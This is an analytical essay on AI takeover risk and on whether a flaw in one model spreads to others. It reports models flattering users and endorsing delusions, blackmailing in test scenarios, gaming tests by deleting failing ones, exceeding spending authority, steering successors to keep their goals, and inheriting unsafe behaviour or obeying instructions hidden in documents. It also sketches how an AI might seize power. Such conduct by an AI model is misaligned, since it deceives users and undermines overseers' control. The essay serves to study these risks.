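Suppose the leader is three months ahead and each developer's systems double in capability every six months. The leader's systems will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, because three months is half a doubling. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, the next takes one and a half, and so on, with the follower on the same path three months behind. After six months, the leader's systems are still only 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. They are nearly five times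 as capable after eleven and a quarter months, and almost 17 times as capable about two and a half weeks later.

The doublings get shorter only if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose that doubling the software's ability doubles the amount of research it can do. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long. If it needs three times as much, it will take 50% longer, and the loop will slow down. Research may also depend on experiments that need a lot of computing power, so even a thousand AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting for computers.

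There is some evidence that AI is speeding up work inside the companies that build it. Epoch AI measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding software, completed code that would normally have taken a very large amount of effort. They did so on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. But the data cover only one codebase, and writing code is only part of AI research. The increase also doesn't establish that each improvement in AI is making the next one come sooner.

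Epoch's index gives some reason to doubt that a strong loop has started. The top score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, whereas a loop strong enough to widen leads rapidly should eventually make it accelerate. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an index point doesn't represent a fixed amount of useful work, and the public scores could miss a faster system that a company was keeping for its own research.

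Even a strong loop would widen the lead only if followers couldn't share its results. Competitors may hire the leader's researchers, steal its model or learn from its products. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would have good reason to keep its best system private, which would also make the loop harder for others to notice.

### How long an attack would take

Attack time is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on what the leader has to defeat. Wiping a competitor's computers might take days, but even some people who expect rapid AI progress doubt that anyone could quickly disable a nuclear-armed country.

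The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that the technological gap between countries could become so large that one of them could disable the others' militaries, including their nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. It also argues that if several groups held such an advantage at different times, at least one would probably use it to entrench its power. The American atomic monopoly is a partial counterexample, although conquering the world would have been much harder for the United States in 1946 than for a country with superintelligent AI in the essay's scenario.

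IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis of superintelligence and nuclear strategy, is more sceptical. It argues that if takeoff lasts months or years, China would probably have time to notice an American lead and respond, unless a breakthrough caught it off guard. Nuclear weapons would make a quick victory harder still. The attacker would have to neutralise them before their owner realised what was happening, and a country can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks.

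The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* adds that armed forces take far longer to adopt a new technology than researchers take to invent it. They have to test it, change their plans and persuade their own bureaucracies. Rodriguez, the interviewer, suggests cyberattacks are perhaps the most plausible way to disable a nuclear response, since an attacker may be able to reach the networks that connect leaders to their weapons even if it can't reach the leaders' bunkers. But a country with 200 warheads could still fire ten of them after a first strike that was 95 percent effective.

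These arguments apply best to governments, which have cities to lose and slow institutions to work through. A misaligned AI might not care about losing cities, and it wouldn't need to change how an army operates. But it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres that a nuclear war could destroy, at least until it could replace them. Nuclear weapons are little protection against an AI that gains power by making money and winning over officials, because nobody would know when to threaten to use them.

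People can start defending themselves before a second AGI exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model fits a conflict between an AGI and humanity, partly because people have no takeoff and therefore no lag. For people already running banks and power companies, the most important delay is the time they take to notice an attack. The leader wins if it can finish its attack before people notice it and defend themselves.

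Suppose the trading firm's agent needs ten days to get to where no one can stop it. If the bank's fraud assistant notices after three days, and the bank and the police need five more to freeze the accounts and shut down the rented computers, they stop the agent two days before it would have succeeded. If the assistant takes six days to notice, they are a day late. A reliable assistant can therefore give them enough time to stop the agent, even if it is much less capable than the agent.

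Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that defenders could also shorten the defence time by using AI to find and repair software weaknesses before an attack begins. Something like this seems to have begun in 2026. In June, two months after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, which Epoch AI reports was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos came out. Attackers can read these disclosures too, and disclosing a vulnerability doesn't repair all the affected computers, so defenders get a head start only if they install the fixes promptly.

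They would also need to keep doing it, because the first advanced system won't be the last. Seventeen models took the lead on Epoch's index in a little over two years. If advanced systems replaced each other as quickly, and each new leader had an independent 2 percent chance of winning before anyone could respond, the chance that at least one of seventeen leaders would win would be about 29 percent. If better monitoring and repairs cut the risk from each leader to 0.2 percent, that chance would fall to about 3 percent.

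## Whether a flaw in the first system spreads to the others

Time to respond helps only if the systems that respond are sound. A bank with a week to stop the rogue trading agent can waste that week if its fraud assistant has the same flaw and doesn't report the agent. Hubinger thought shared flaws were likely because organisations would cheaply copy, license or imitate the first system, or use it to build its successors, and because latecomers would be too far behind to matter.

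Copying or licensing the first system would put many copies of one model into use, all with the same flaws. Imitating it would produce separately trained systems, which would share its flaws only if the training method causes them. A system that helps build its successors could pass on a flaw even after its developers change the training method.

As Hubinger expected in 2020, many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. But OpenAI and Anthropic each train their own leading models, and according to Epoch AI's figures, latecomers are closer behind than he expected. A group with unusual methods can therefore own an important system. That adds variety, but a careless group's system may also be nearly as capable as the leader's.

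### Alike in what respect

The commenter who disagreed with Hubinger about fine-tuning wanted people to always specify how systems are alike, and expected systems to share algorithms but not fine-tuning data. Another reader expected similar algorithms to produce different trained models. This reader also thought that somebody would pay for a second run after seeing the first succeed, however expensive training was.

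The commenter asked whether Hubinger's answer, that fine-tuning only points a general system at a task, already applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and if not, what would have to change. Hubinger replied, while quite uncertain, that the system would have to be a fairly coherent "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself pursues a goal. His claim therefore depends on the kind of system being fine-tuned. A few weeks of training on insurance forms may not change the goal of a system that has one settled goal. But if a system's behaviour is more like a bundle of habits, the same training can change some habits and not others, and two companies' versions can diverge.

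If the systems do have settled goals, exact copies would share the same one. Hubinger thought a misaligned system that helps build the next could also steer it towards the same goal. When developers share no models or data, his only remaining reason to expect their systems to share a goal is that a shared training recipe favours the same simple substitutes for what people wanted.

Hubinger thought that nearly everyone building an AI system would want it aligned, and that copying the previous developer's alignment strategy would be the easiest and safest-looking choice. He was answering someone who asked whether a second developer might copy the method for building the system but skip the alignment work, since a system can do its job without it. If Hubinger is right, a weakness in the first developer's alignment strategy would spread to later systems.

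There is also a statistical reason to expect large systems to resemble one another. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of network many times, with different random starting points and different samples of data. For a network that predicts numbers, the average squared error on a new example splits into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance is how much a network's predictions differ between training runs. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that it first rises and then falls as networks grow, so past a certain size, separate runs of a bigger network give more similar predictions.

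This only partly supports Hubinger, because the result concerns average predictions on data like the training data. The dangerous differences may appear in rare situations that training never covered. For example, two systems could agree on 99.9 percent of requests but respond differently to a request for access to the company's bank account.

### The same wrong answers

Researchers have measured how often today's models fail together, mostly using exams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

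On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Some pairs were nearly identical, including Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

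More accurate models agreed more. The regression for the first leaderboard predicts a 60 percent agreement rate for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two points. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two accurate models would give the same answer where the key is wrong.

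Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead match on 91 percent, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this version by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

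"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Shared errors can make a group of systems much less useful than it looks. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Many of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the 20 firms did not give applicants 20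 independent chances.

The same applies to AI systems that check one another, because a grader is likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the exam.

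Shared exam errors are evidence that companies are training on similar material in similar ways, which makes other shared faults more plausible. But none of this measures alignment directly. Two models can give the same wrong date for a battle without sharing a tendency to deceive people.

### What two companies found in each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misconduct, using the tests they normally ran on their own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which covered four OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's. A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, played the user in more than a thousand long conversations, and another version graded the replies.

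All the models except OpenAI's o3 were sycophantic to some degree, meaning that they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In the worst cases they encouraged people who seemed to be having delusions. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which came from different companies. Typically, the model first suggested that the person seek help, then endorsed the delusion several messages later.

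Other faults varied widely between models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, sometimes when simply asked. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious still. On this measure, o3 was closer to Claude Sonnet 4, a competitor's model, than to GPT-4.1, which came from the same developer as o3.

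The exercise also used Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, fictional office scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak documents to get its way. GPT-4.1 misbehaved about as often overall as Anthropic's Sonnet models. In a modified version, o3 blackmailed someone in 9 percent of trials and o4-mini in 1 percent. Bowman and colleagues warned against ranking models by these numbers, partly because Anthropic had designed the scenarios around Claude's known faults and partly because some models misbehaved in ways the test didn't count.

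Another reason for caution is that a Claude model did the grading. It rarely had information identifying the model it was grading, but Goel and colleagues' graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves based on the answers alone. The OpenAI models also made more errors because they had to use tools through an unfamiliar text format.

These results count against the strongest version of Hubinger's prediction, that all the systems in use at a given time will be about equally aligned. In 2025 they were not, at least in how they responded to harmful requests. But the results don't show whether the models fail in the same situations. Suppose two assistants each misbehave in 10 percent of situations. If their failures are unrelated, both will misbehave in 1 percent of situations. If they fail in the same situations, both will misbehave in 10 percent, and using one to check the other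 adds nothing. To find out which is the case, testers would have to publish what each model did in each scenario, as the exam leaderboards do.

### How a flaw passes from teacher to student

Systems can also share a flaw because one learned it from another. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. A company might have its best model answer a million customer questions, then train a smaller and cheaper model on those answers. If the teacher flatters customers, the student's training data will contain many examples of flattery.

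A student model doesn't necessarily acquire all of its teacher's traits. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for the ordinary models. But they were only slightly more toxic, and they were better at protecting private information, which they leaked 5 percent of the time in one privacy test, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary models.

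A developer might hope to stop bad traits by deleting any example that displays them. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can fail, in an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
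3. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", although its training data never mentioned an animal.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. In a simplified version, a small change Δ to the weights turns the original model into the teacher. On any set of prompts, this changes the model's outputs by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. Training a copy of the original to match the teacher's outputs then pushes its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ:

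Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so a small training step moves the student towards the teacher or not at all, even if the prompts are only about numbers. If the student started from different weights, the same change Δ would have a different effect on it, and the argument would no longer apply.

In several experiments, a model's traits did not spread to models from other developers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass between a Qwen model and OLMo, an unrelated open model, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher model trained to count letters in words passed some of its ability to another copy of the same model through answers to ordinary instructions. But a student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, practically the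 same as the 9.3 percent for a student whose teacher had no special training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the barrier does not block all transfer. They used small open models whose makers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

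| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

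A shared starting point makes transfer far stronger, but transfer can happen without one. Most gains between unrelated models were tiny, but one student gained 61 points despite sharing neither the teacher's weights nor its data order. These models are hundreds of times smaller than a modern chatbot, so the percentages may not apply to one.

### Whether the effect is real outside the laboratory

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent ways it can change the model. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

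Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for every rank, and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully retrained student. Transfer also increased with more data and with penalties that keep the student close to its original weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full retraining in a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

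A company adapting someone else's model is likely to choose the cheap methods. Feng and colleagues found that light training did not limit what the student picked up, though one might have expected it to.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the trait can depend on context, still stands. In one experiment, a student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 13 percent when given none. A tester who used different instructions from the eventual customer's could miss most of the effect.

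A favourite animal is also a poor proxy for a dangerous goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls may have acquired the teacher's preference or merely the idea of owls. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students may also acquire a related trait instead of the original. A developer who looked only for the teacher's exact fault might therefore approve a student with a related one.

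Experiments on bad behaviour itself are more worrying. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on filtered records of an unsafe agent's work. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the agent's commands actually ran, it was 20 points higher than in a comparison student. The results varied widely between training runs. A teacher that misbehaved only after a trigger didn't pass this on, but the researchers had instilled the behaviour only weakly. So we don't know whether students would inherit the fault Hubinger feared most, in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

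In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, word by word, so there is no teacher-written text to inspect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment still passed to the student.

Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between unrelated models better than numbers do. In phantom transfer experiments, a teacher model is told, for example, to admire the United Kingdom. It then answers everyday questions, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the country. Students from other model families can still pick up the admiration. According to Feng and colleagues, the answers contain faint hints of the preference that people and AI graders can often spot by reading them. Developers who train on a competitor's prose therefore have some chance of catching the problem, whereas they would notice nothing by reading a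 list of numbers.

### From one generation to the next

If a flaw passes from one system to the next, we can ask how long it lasts. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of the previous generation's flaw, and the training method adds a fresh amount n every time. If F is the size of the flaw, then:

F(next) = r × F(now) + n

After five generations, r⁵ of the first system's flaw is left, which is 59 percent if each generation keeps 90 percent and 3 percent if each keeps half. The flaw that the method adds builds up over the generations and levels off at n / (1 − r), so if each generation keeps half, the lasting flaw is twice what the method adds each time. A perfectly aligned first system wouldn't change that level, because the method would still add its own flaw in every generation.

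Developers reduce the faults they can see. In the introduction to its half of the joint exercise, OpenAI (2025) claimed that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic than the models Anthropic had tested. Bowman and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. These are the companies' own assessments, but they fit the commenter's point that people correct deployed systems, though this doesn't extend to faults that nobody has noticed.

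AI systems that do research could raise the fraction that survives. A developer might let its current system choose the next one's training examples, write its tests and grade the results. If that system behaved like the graders in Goel and colleagues' experiment, it would tend to approve of a successor that makes the same mistakes it does, even without intending to. A system that wanted to preserve its goal could also deliberately choose examples that favour the goal and tests that fail to detect it. The animal experiments don't show how well this would work, because the teachers in them weren't trying to influence their students.

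### Which differences make failures less alike

Earlier we saw that a hundred independent systems protect people far better than a hundred copies. Real systems will be somewhere between the two, and a standard formula shows how much a modest resemblance costs. Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems' alignment, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that all are aligned or none is. The share of aligned systems among n of them is then as unpredictable as it would be among this many independent ones:

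n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred systems are equivalent to about nine independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and to about three if it is 0.3. However many systems people add, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Nobody has measured ρ for alignment, and similarity scores from exams are no substitute for it. But the formula suggests that making systems less alike would soon be more useful than making more of them.

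Buying from different developers seems to do fairly little by itself to prevent shared flaws. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven points, so most of the agreement came from something the companies share. o3 and GPT-4.1 behaved very differently even though OpenAI made both.

Using a different base model, the general model that a company adapts, looks like the best protection against inheriting a hidden flaw. Tang and colleagues found that transfer falls sharply between models with different starting weights. A different base model protects much less against flaws that come from a common training recipe, since models with unrelated weights still make many of the same mistakes.

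Training data and fine-tuning probably matter more for those. Goel and colleagues found that the similarity score between Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and Meta's Llama rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The developers may have used similar instruction data, which would explain the increase.

A different architecture, the basic design of the network, may also help. Falcon has a version built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. After instruction training, this version's similarity to Llama was only 0.07. Goel and colleagues still thought architecture mattered less than data and fine-tuning, partly because the two untuned Falcon models resembled each other more than either resembled a competitor's. With evidence from only one Mamba model, either interpretation could be right.

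The least tested difference between systems is the objective, or what training rewards. If Hubinger is right that systems learn to pursue simple substitutes for what people wanted, then rewarding one system for profit and another for accurate fraud reports should lead to different substitutes. The contrast between o3, a specialised reasoning model, and GPT-4.1 is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

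So the second premise, that the first system's misalignment doesn't spread to the rest, is plausible for systems with separate base models and training data, but doubtful for the many products that companies build on one popular model. Customers may not know which kind they have bought. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* recommends treating a system's ancestry, including the models whose outputs it was trained on, as part of the evidence about its safety.

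The bank that has three assistants inspect each large transfer would have good reason to ask for that information. Suppose each assistant misses one fraudulent transfer in ten. If their faults were unrelated, all three would miss the same transfer only once in a thousand. If all three suppliers had adapted the same base model and kept the same blind spot, all three would miss one in ten. Replacing one of them with an assistant not derived from that model would lower the rate to one in a hundred, provided its faults were unrelated to the others'.

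## What assistants and tools must do for their users, and what competition between them adds

The bank's three assistants could have unrelated faults and still serve the bank badly. One might push its maker's insurance policies, and another might obey instructions hidden in a payment form. So the argument for relying on other systems also needs its third premise, that developers can make assistants and tools that serve their users. How hard this is depends on what serving a user involves, and an assistant has to do much more than a tool.

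### What an assistant has to do

Suppose a baker has an assistant that orders her flour, and the company that provides it earns a commission from one of the mills. An aligned assistant would still order from whichever mill suits the baker best. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a drug company sponsors an AI model that advises doctors. The model favours better treatments, other things being equal, but it also favours the sponsor's drugs. It may be doing exactly what its operator wants and still be misaligned with the doctor. Better training methods won't fix this if the sponsor has no reason to use them.

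The assistant should also give honest advice, including advice the baker won't like. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) explains how training can work against this. If developers reward an adviser for its clients' results, it can get more reward by manipulating clients into the choices it expects to turn out best. Rewarding it only for predicting the results of each choice gives it much less incentive to manipulate anyone. An adviser trained this way would tell the baker the likely costs and risks of opening another shop and leave the decision to her. But Drexler also warned that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing rather than accurate. Bowman and colleagues found flattery in all but one of the models they tested, which supports his concern.

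The assistant must also stay within the authority the baker has given it. She might let it spend up to £500 a week without asking. If the price of butter jumps and it spends £900 because it is sure she would approve, it has exceeded that authority, even if she does approve. She can easily check whether it stayed within £500, but not whether its judgement is good enough to do without a limit.

Finally, an assistant has to keep working for its user when another system tries to take it over. A supplier's invoice might contain hidden instructions to forward customers' card details. A much more capable system might persuade the assistant to help without any such trick. If the leader is misaligned, this requirement may matter more than the others, because an assistant that is normally honest and careful is no use to the defenders if the leader can take it over.

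### What a tool has to do

A tool needs only to be reliable and to have no hidden function. A baker's scales, for example, are unreliable if they read five percent heavy. If they weigh correctly but also send her recipes to a competitor, they have a hidden function.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a clear example of a tool. A laboratory can test its reliability by comparing some of its predictions with experimental results. A hidden function would be harder to find. Suppose someone had altered the program so that it was right about 10,000 proteins and wrong about one that a competitor's drug targets. A laboratory that checked 100 predictions at random would have a 1 percent chance of including that one. But the program can't respond to being checked or act on its predictions.

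A coding agent works on a narrow subject too, but it reads files, runs commands and decides what to do next. One request may lead to hundreds of actions before a person looks at the result. The agent therefore needs most of what an assistant needs. It should change only the files it has permission to change, report honestly which tests failed, and ignore instructions in code it downloads.

A negotiating agent may have an even narrower job, such as agreeing a price for a year's flour. Suppose the baker would pay up to £1.20 a kilo. Her agent must keep that figure from the mill's agent while telling the baker the truth about every offer. The mill's agent will try to sway her agent throughout, so resisting influence is a large part of the job. If one company provides both agents and takes a fee on each sale, it gains from a quick deal at any price.

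So a system with a narrow job isn't necessarily a tool. How much it can do before anyone checks and whether it deals with others who would like to influence it matter more.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler argues that most useful AI could be more like AlphaFold 2 than like the negotiating agent. That would make the third premise much easier to satisfy. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as performing services, which are tasks that somebody wants done, in bounded time and with bounded resources. A translation system might be better than any human translator and draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, but still do nothing except translate.

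People usually object that a collection of narrow services can't match a general intelligence, which could learn to do anything. Drexler replies that developing new services is itself a service. If AI systems can research, design and test new AI systems, the collection can eventually cover any task, although no single system in it has general goals. People could still build general agents, but as one product among many.

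Drexler applies this to a well-known worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in its goal forbids this. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as a single task for one system to learn. Some systems would model cells, others would plan experiments or compare proposals, and people would approve any trial on patients, as the law already requires. None of these systems would have the job of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to kidnap anyone.

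Drexler adds that a component that spends effort on anything but its task is less efficient, so developers who select for performance will tend to drop it. This argument is convincing for wasted effort but less so for cheating, which can improve a system's score. For example, a coding agent can get a program to pass its tests by deleting the one that fails.

Four years after the report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that the report's model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That seems partly right, because people mostly use language models for separate, short jobs. But the same language model does all of these jobs, and companies also sell it as a coding agent, so the services share one system that is general enough to act on its own.

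A deep rejection of anthropomorphism is central to Drexler's thinking, according to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect AI systems to have goals because every intelligence they had known before came from biological evolution, which shaped their intuitions about intelligence. An animal had to keep itself alive to have offspring, but a translation program became good at translating without having to keep itself alive, so we can't assume that it will try to.

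If Drexler is right, "the first advanced system" may be a set of separate services that together can do research, persuasion and cyber operations. These services would exist before anyone built a general agent that does all three. He expects people facing a dangerous agent to already have very capable services for advice and security.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

A company that lets its systems act without waiting for people may beat one that doesn't. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews Drexler's model alongside such competitive pressures, and leaves open whether power-seeking agents will be the normal outcome.

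Drexler accepts that competition will push people to give up control of fast decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thinks strategic decisions are different because quality matters more than speed. If a system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose between. A strategy made slowly can still allow for fast action, as with United States nuclear strategy, which has been revised over decades and provides for a very quick counterstrike. Senior people can therefore keep their authority over strategy without losing much, and Drexler expects that they will want to keep it.

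This may well be true of boards and governments, but it doesn't address the rogue trading agent, and trading is one of Drexler's own examples of work that machines will take over. Even if the firm's directors reviewed its strategy every quarter and approved every change, the agent would still have moved the money between Monday and Thursday, before the next review.

Another problem, raised by a commenter on Drexler's update, is that bounded services may do everything the productive economy needs, but someone who simply wants more money would still pay a great deal for an agent that earns it by any available means, with hardly any supervision.

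Long tasks may have a similar effect even if nobody wants an open-ended agent. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that systems which can do long tasks will tend to behave as if they want things. A system managing a six-month building project must notice each obstacle and find a way round it, and from outside this looks much like wanting the building. A commenter on the essay objected that he could draw up a plan to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. Someone replied that the issue was whether a system could draw up such a plan without wanting anything at all.

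Another comment there helps with the third premise by distinguishing a language model on its own from a system built around it. The model may have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless someone adds a prompt or a surrounding program meant to supply them, but customers can add those themselves. A developer might test a model as a tool that answers one question at a time, and a customer might then run it in a loop, with access to a bank account and instructions to carry on until it has doubled the money. The developer's tests would be of little use in predicting how that system behaves.

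So developers can probably make many reliable tools, but competition will keep producing systems that have to meet the longer list of requirements. Few of those systems will meet all of them, because some providers won't know how and others would lose money by trying.

### Choosing between providers when none is aligned

A user may still do well if she can choose between several imperfect assistants. Collina and colleagues model this mathematically. Each provider knows things that the user doesn't. Each provider first fixes how its model will respond in any conversation, as a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user finds out what the models are like, consults them, and then acts. Everyone's payoff, or utility, depends on what she does and on the facts. Collina and colleagues ask how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only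 its own model.

No provider has to share the user's values. Instead, some weighted average of the providers' utilities must come close to hers:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

Here u is the user's utility, U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities, and c is a constant that shifts the scale. The weights w₁ to wₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and ε is the most the weighted average can be off by. The condition is that the user's utility lies approximately inside the convex hull of the providers' utilities, which is the set of all such weighted averages. In the medical example, each drug has one manufacturer. If every manufacturer sponsors a model, their biases cancel out and the simple average of their utilities matches the doctor's.

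A smaller example shows why this helps. The baker needs an oven, and two companies offer assistants that recommend one. The budget company gives 80 percent weight to savings and 20 percent to quality, and the premium company does the reverse. The baker gives 40 percent to savings and 60 percent to quality. Each company cares which oven she buys, even if the other company's assistant recommends it.

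| Oven | Savings | Quality | Worth to budget company | Worth to premium company | Worth to baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Standard | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Deluxe | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The baker's figure is always one-third of the budget company's plus two-thirds of the premium company's, so the condition holds exactly. She can't tell from the brochures which oven is which. For simplicity, suppose she asks other bakers how each assistant's recommendations turned out, picks the better assistant, and buys the oven it recommends.

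If the budget company had no competitor, it would sell the baker the basic oven, worth 0.52 to her. The premium company on its own would sell her the deluxe oven, worth 0.64 to her. If both assistants are available and each recommends its maker's favourite, she chooses the premium company's assistant. The deluxe oven is the budget company's worst outcome, worth only 0.28 to it. If its assistant recommends the standard oven instead, the baker chooses that assistant and the company gets 0.72. The premium company can't change her choice by recommending the deluxe oven. The budget company might then try sometimes recommending the basic oven, but the premium company could attract the baker by always recommending the standard one.

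The baker gets at least 0.76 in every equilibrium. If she got less, either company could win her by always recommending the standard oven. Both would decline to do this only if the budget company was already getting at least 0.72 and the premium company at least 0.78. One-third of 0.72 plus two-thirds of 0.78 is 0.76, so the baker would already be getting at least 0.76.

Collina and colleagues prove the same result in general. If the user picks one model after a trial, then in every equilibrium she gets at least U* − 2ε, where U* is what she would have got from a perfectly aligned provider. If she instead consults all the models before each decision, the same guarantee holds as long as a perfectly aligned model could have shown her the best action.

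Another theorem covers a user who is not perfectly rational. She tells the models honestly what she thinks of each option, then chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated value), so she usually picks the one she rates highest. The randomness in her choice lowers her payoff by at most ln(number of options)/λ on average, or about 0.055 for three ovens if λ is 20. She still does as well as if she had all the models' information, apart from this loss, the alignment error and an estimation error that shrinks as the conversations get longer. This theorem also requires her knowledge and the models' knowledge to overlap, in the sense that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

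### Why several opinions aren't enough

The providers have to compete for the user, because collecting opinions from companies that ignore each other isn't enough. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and her utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities.

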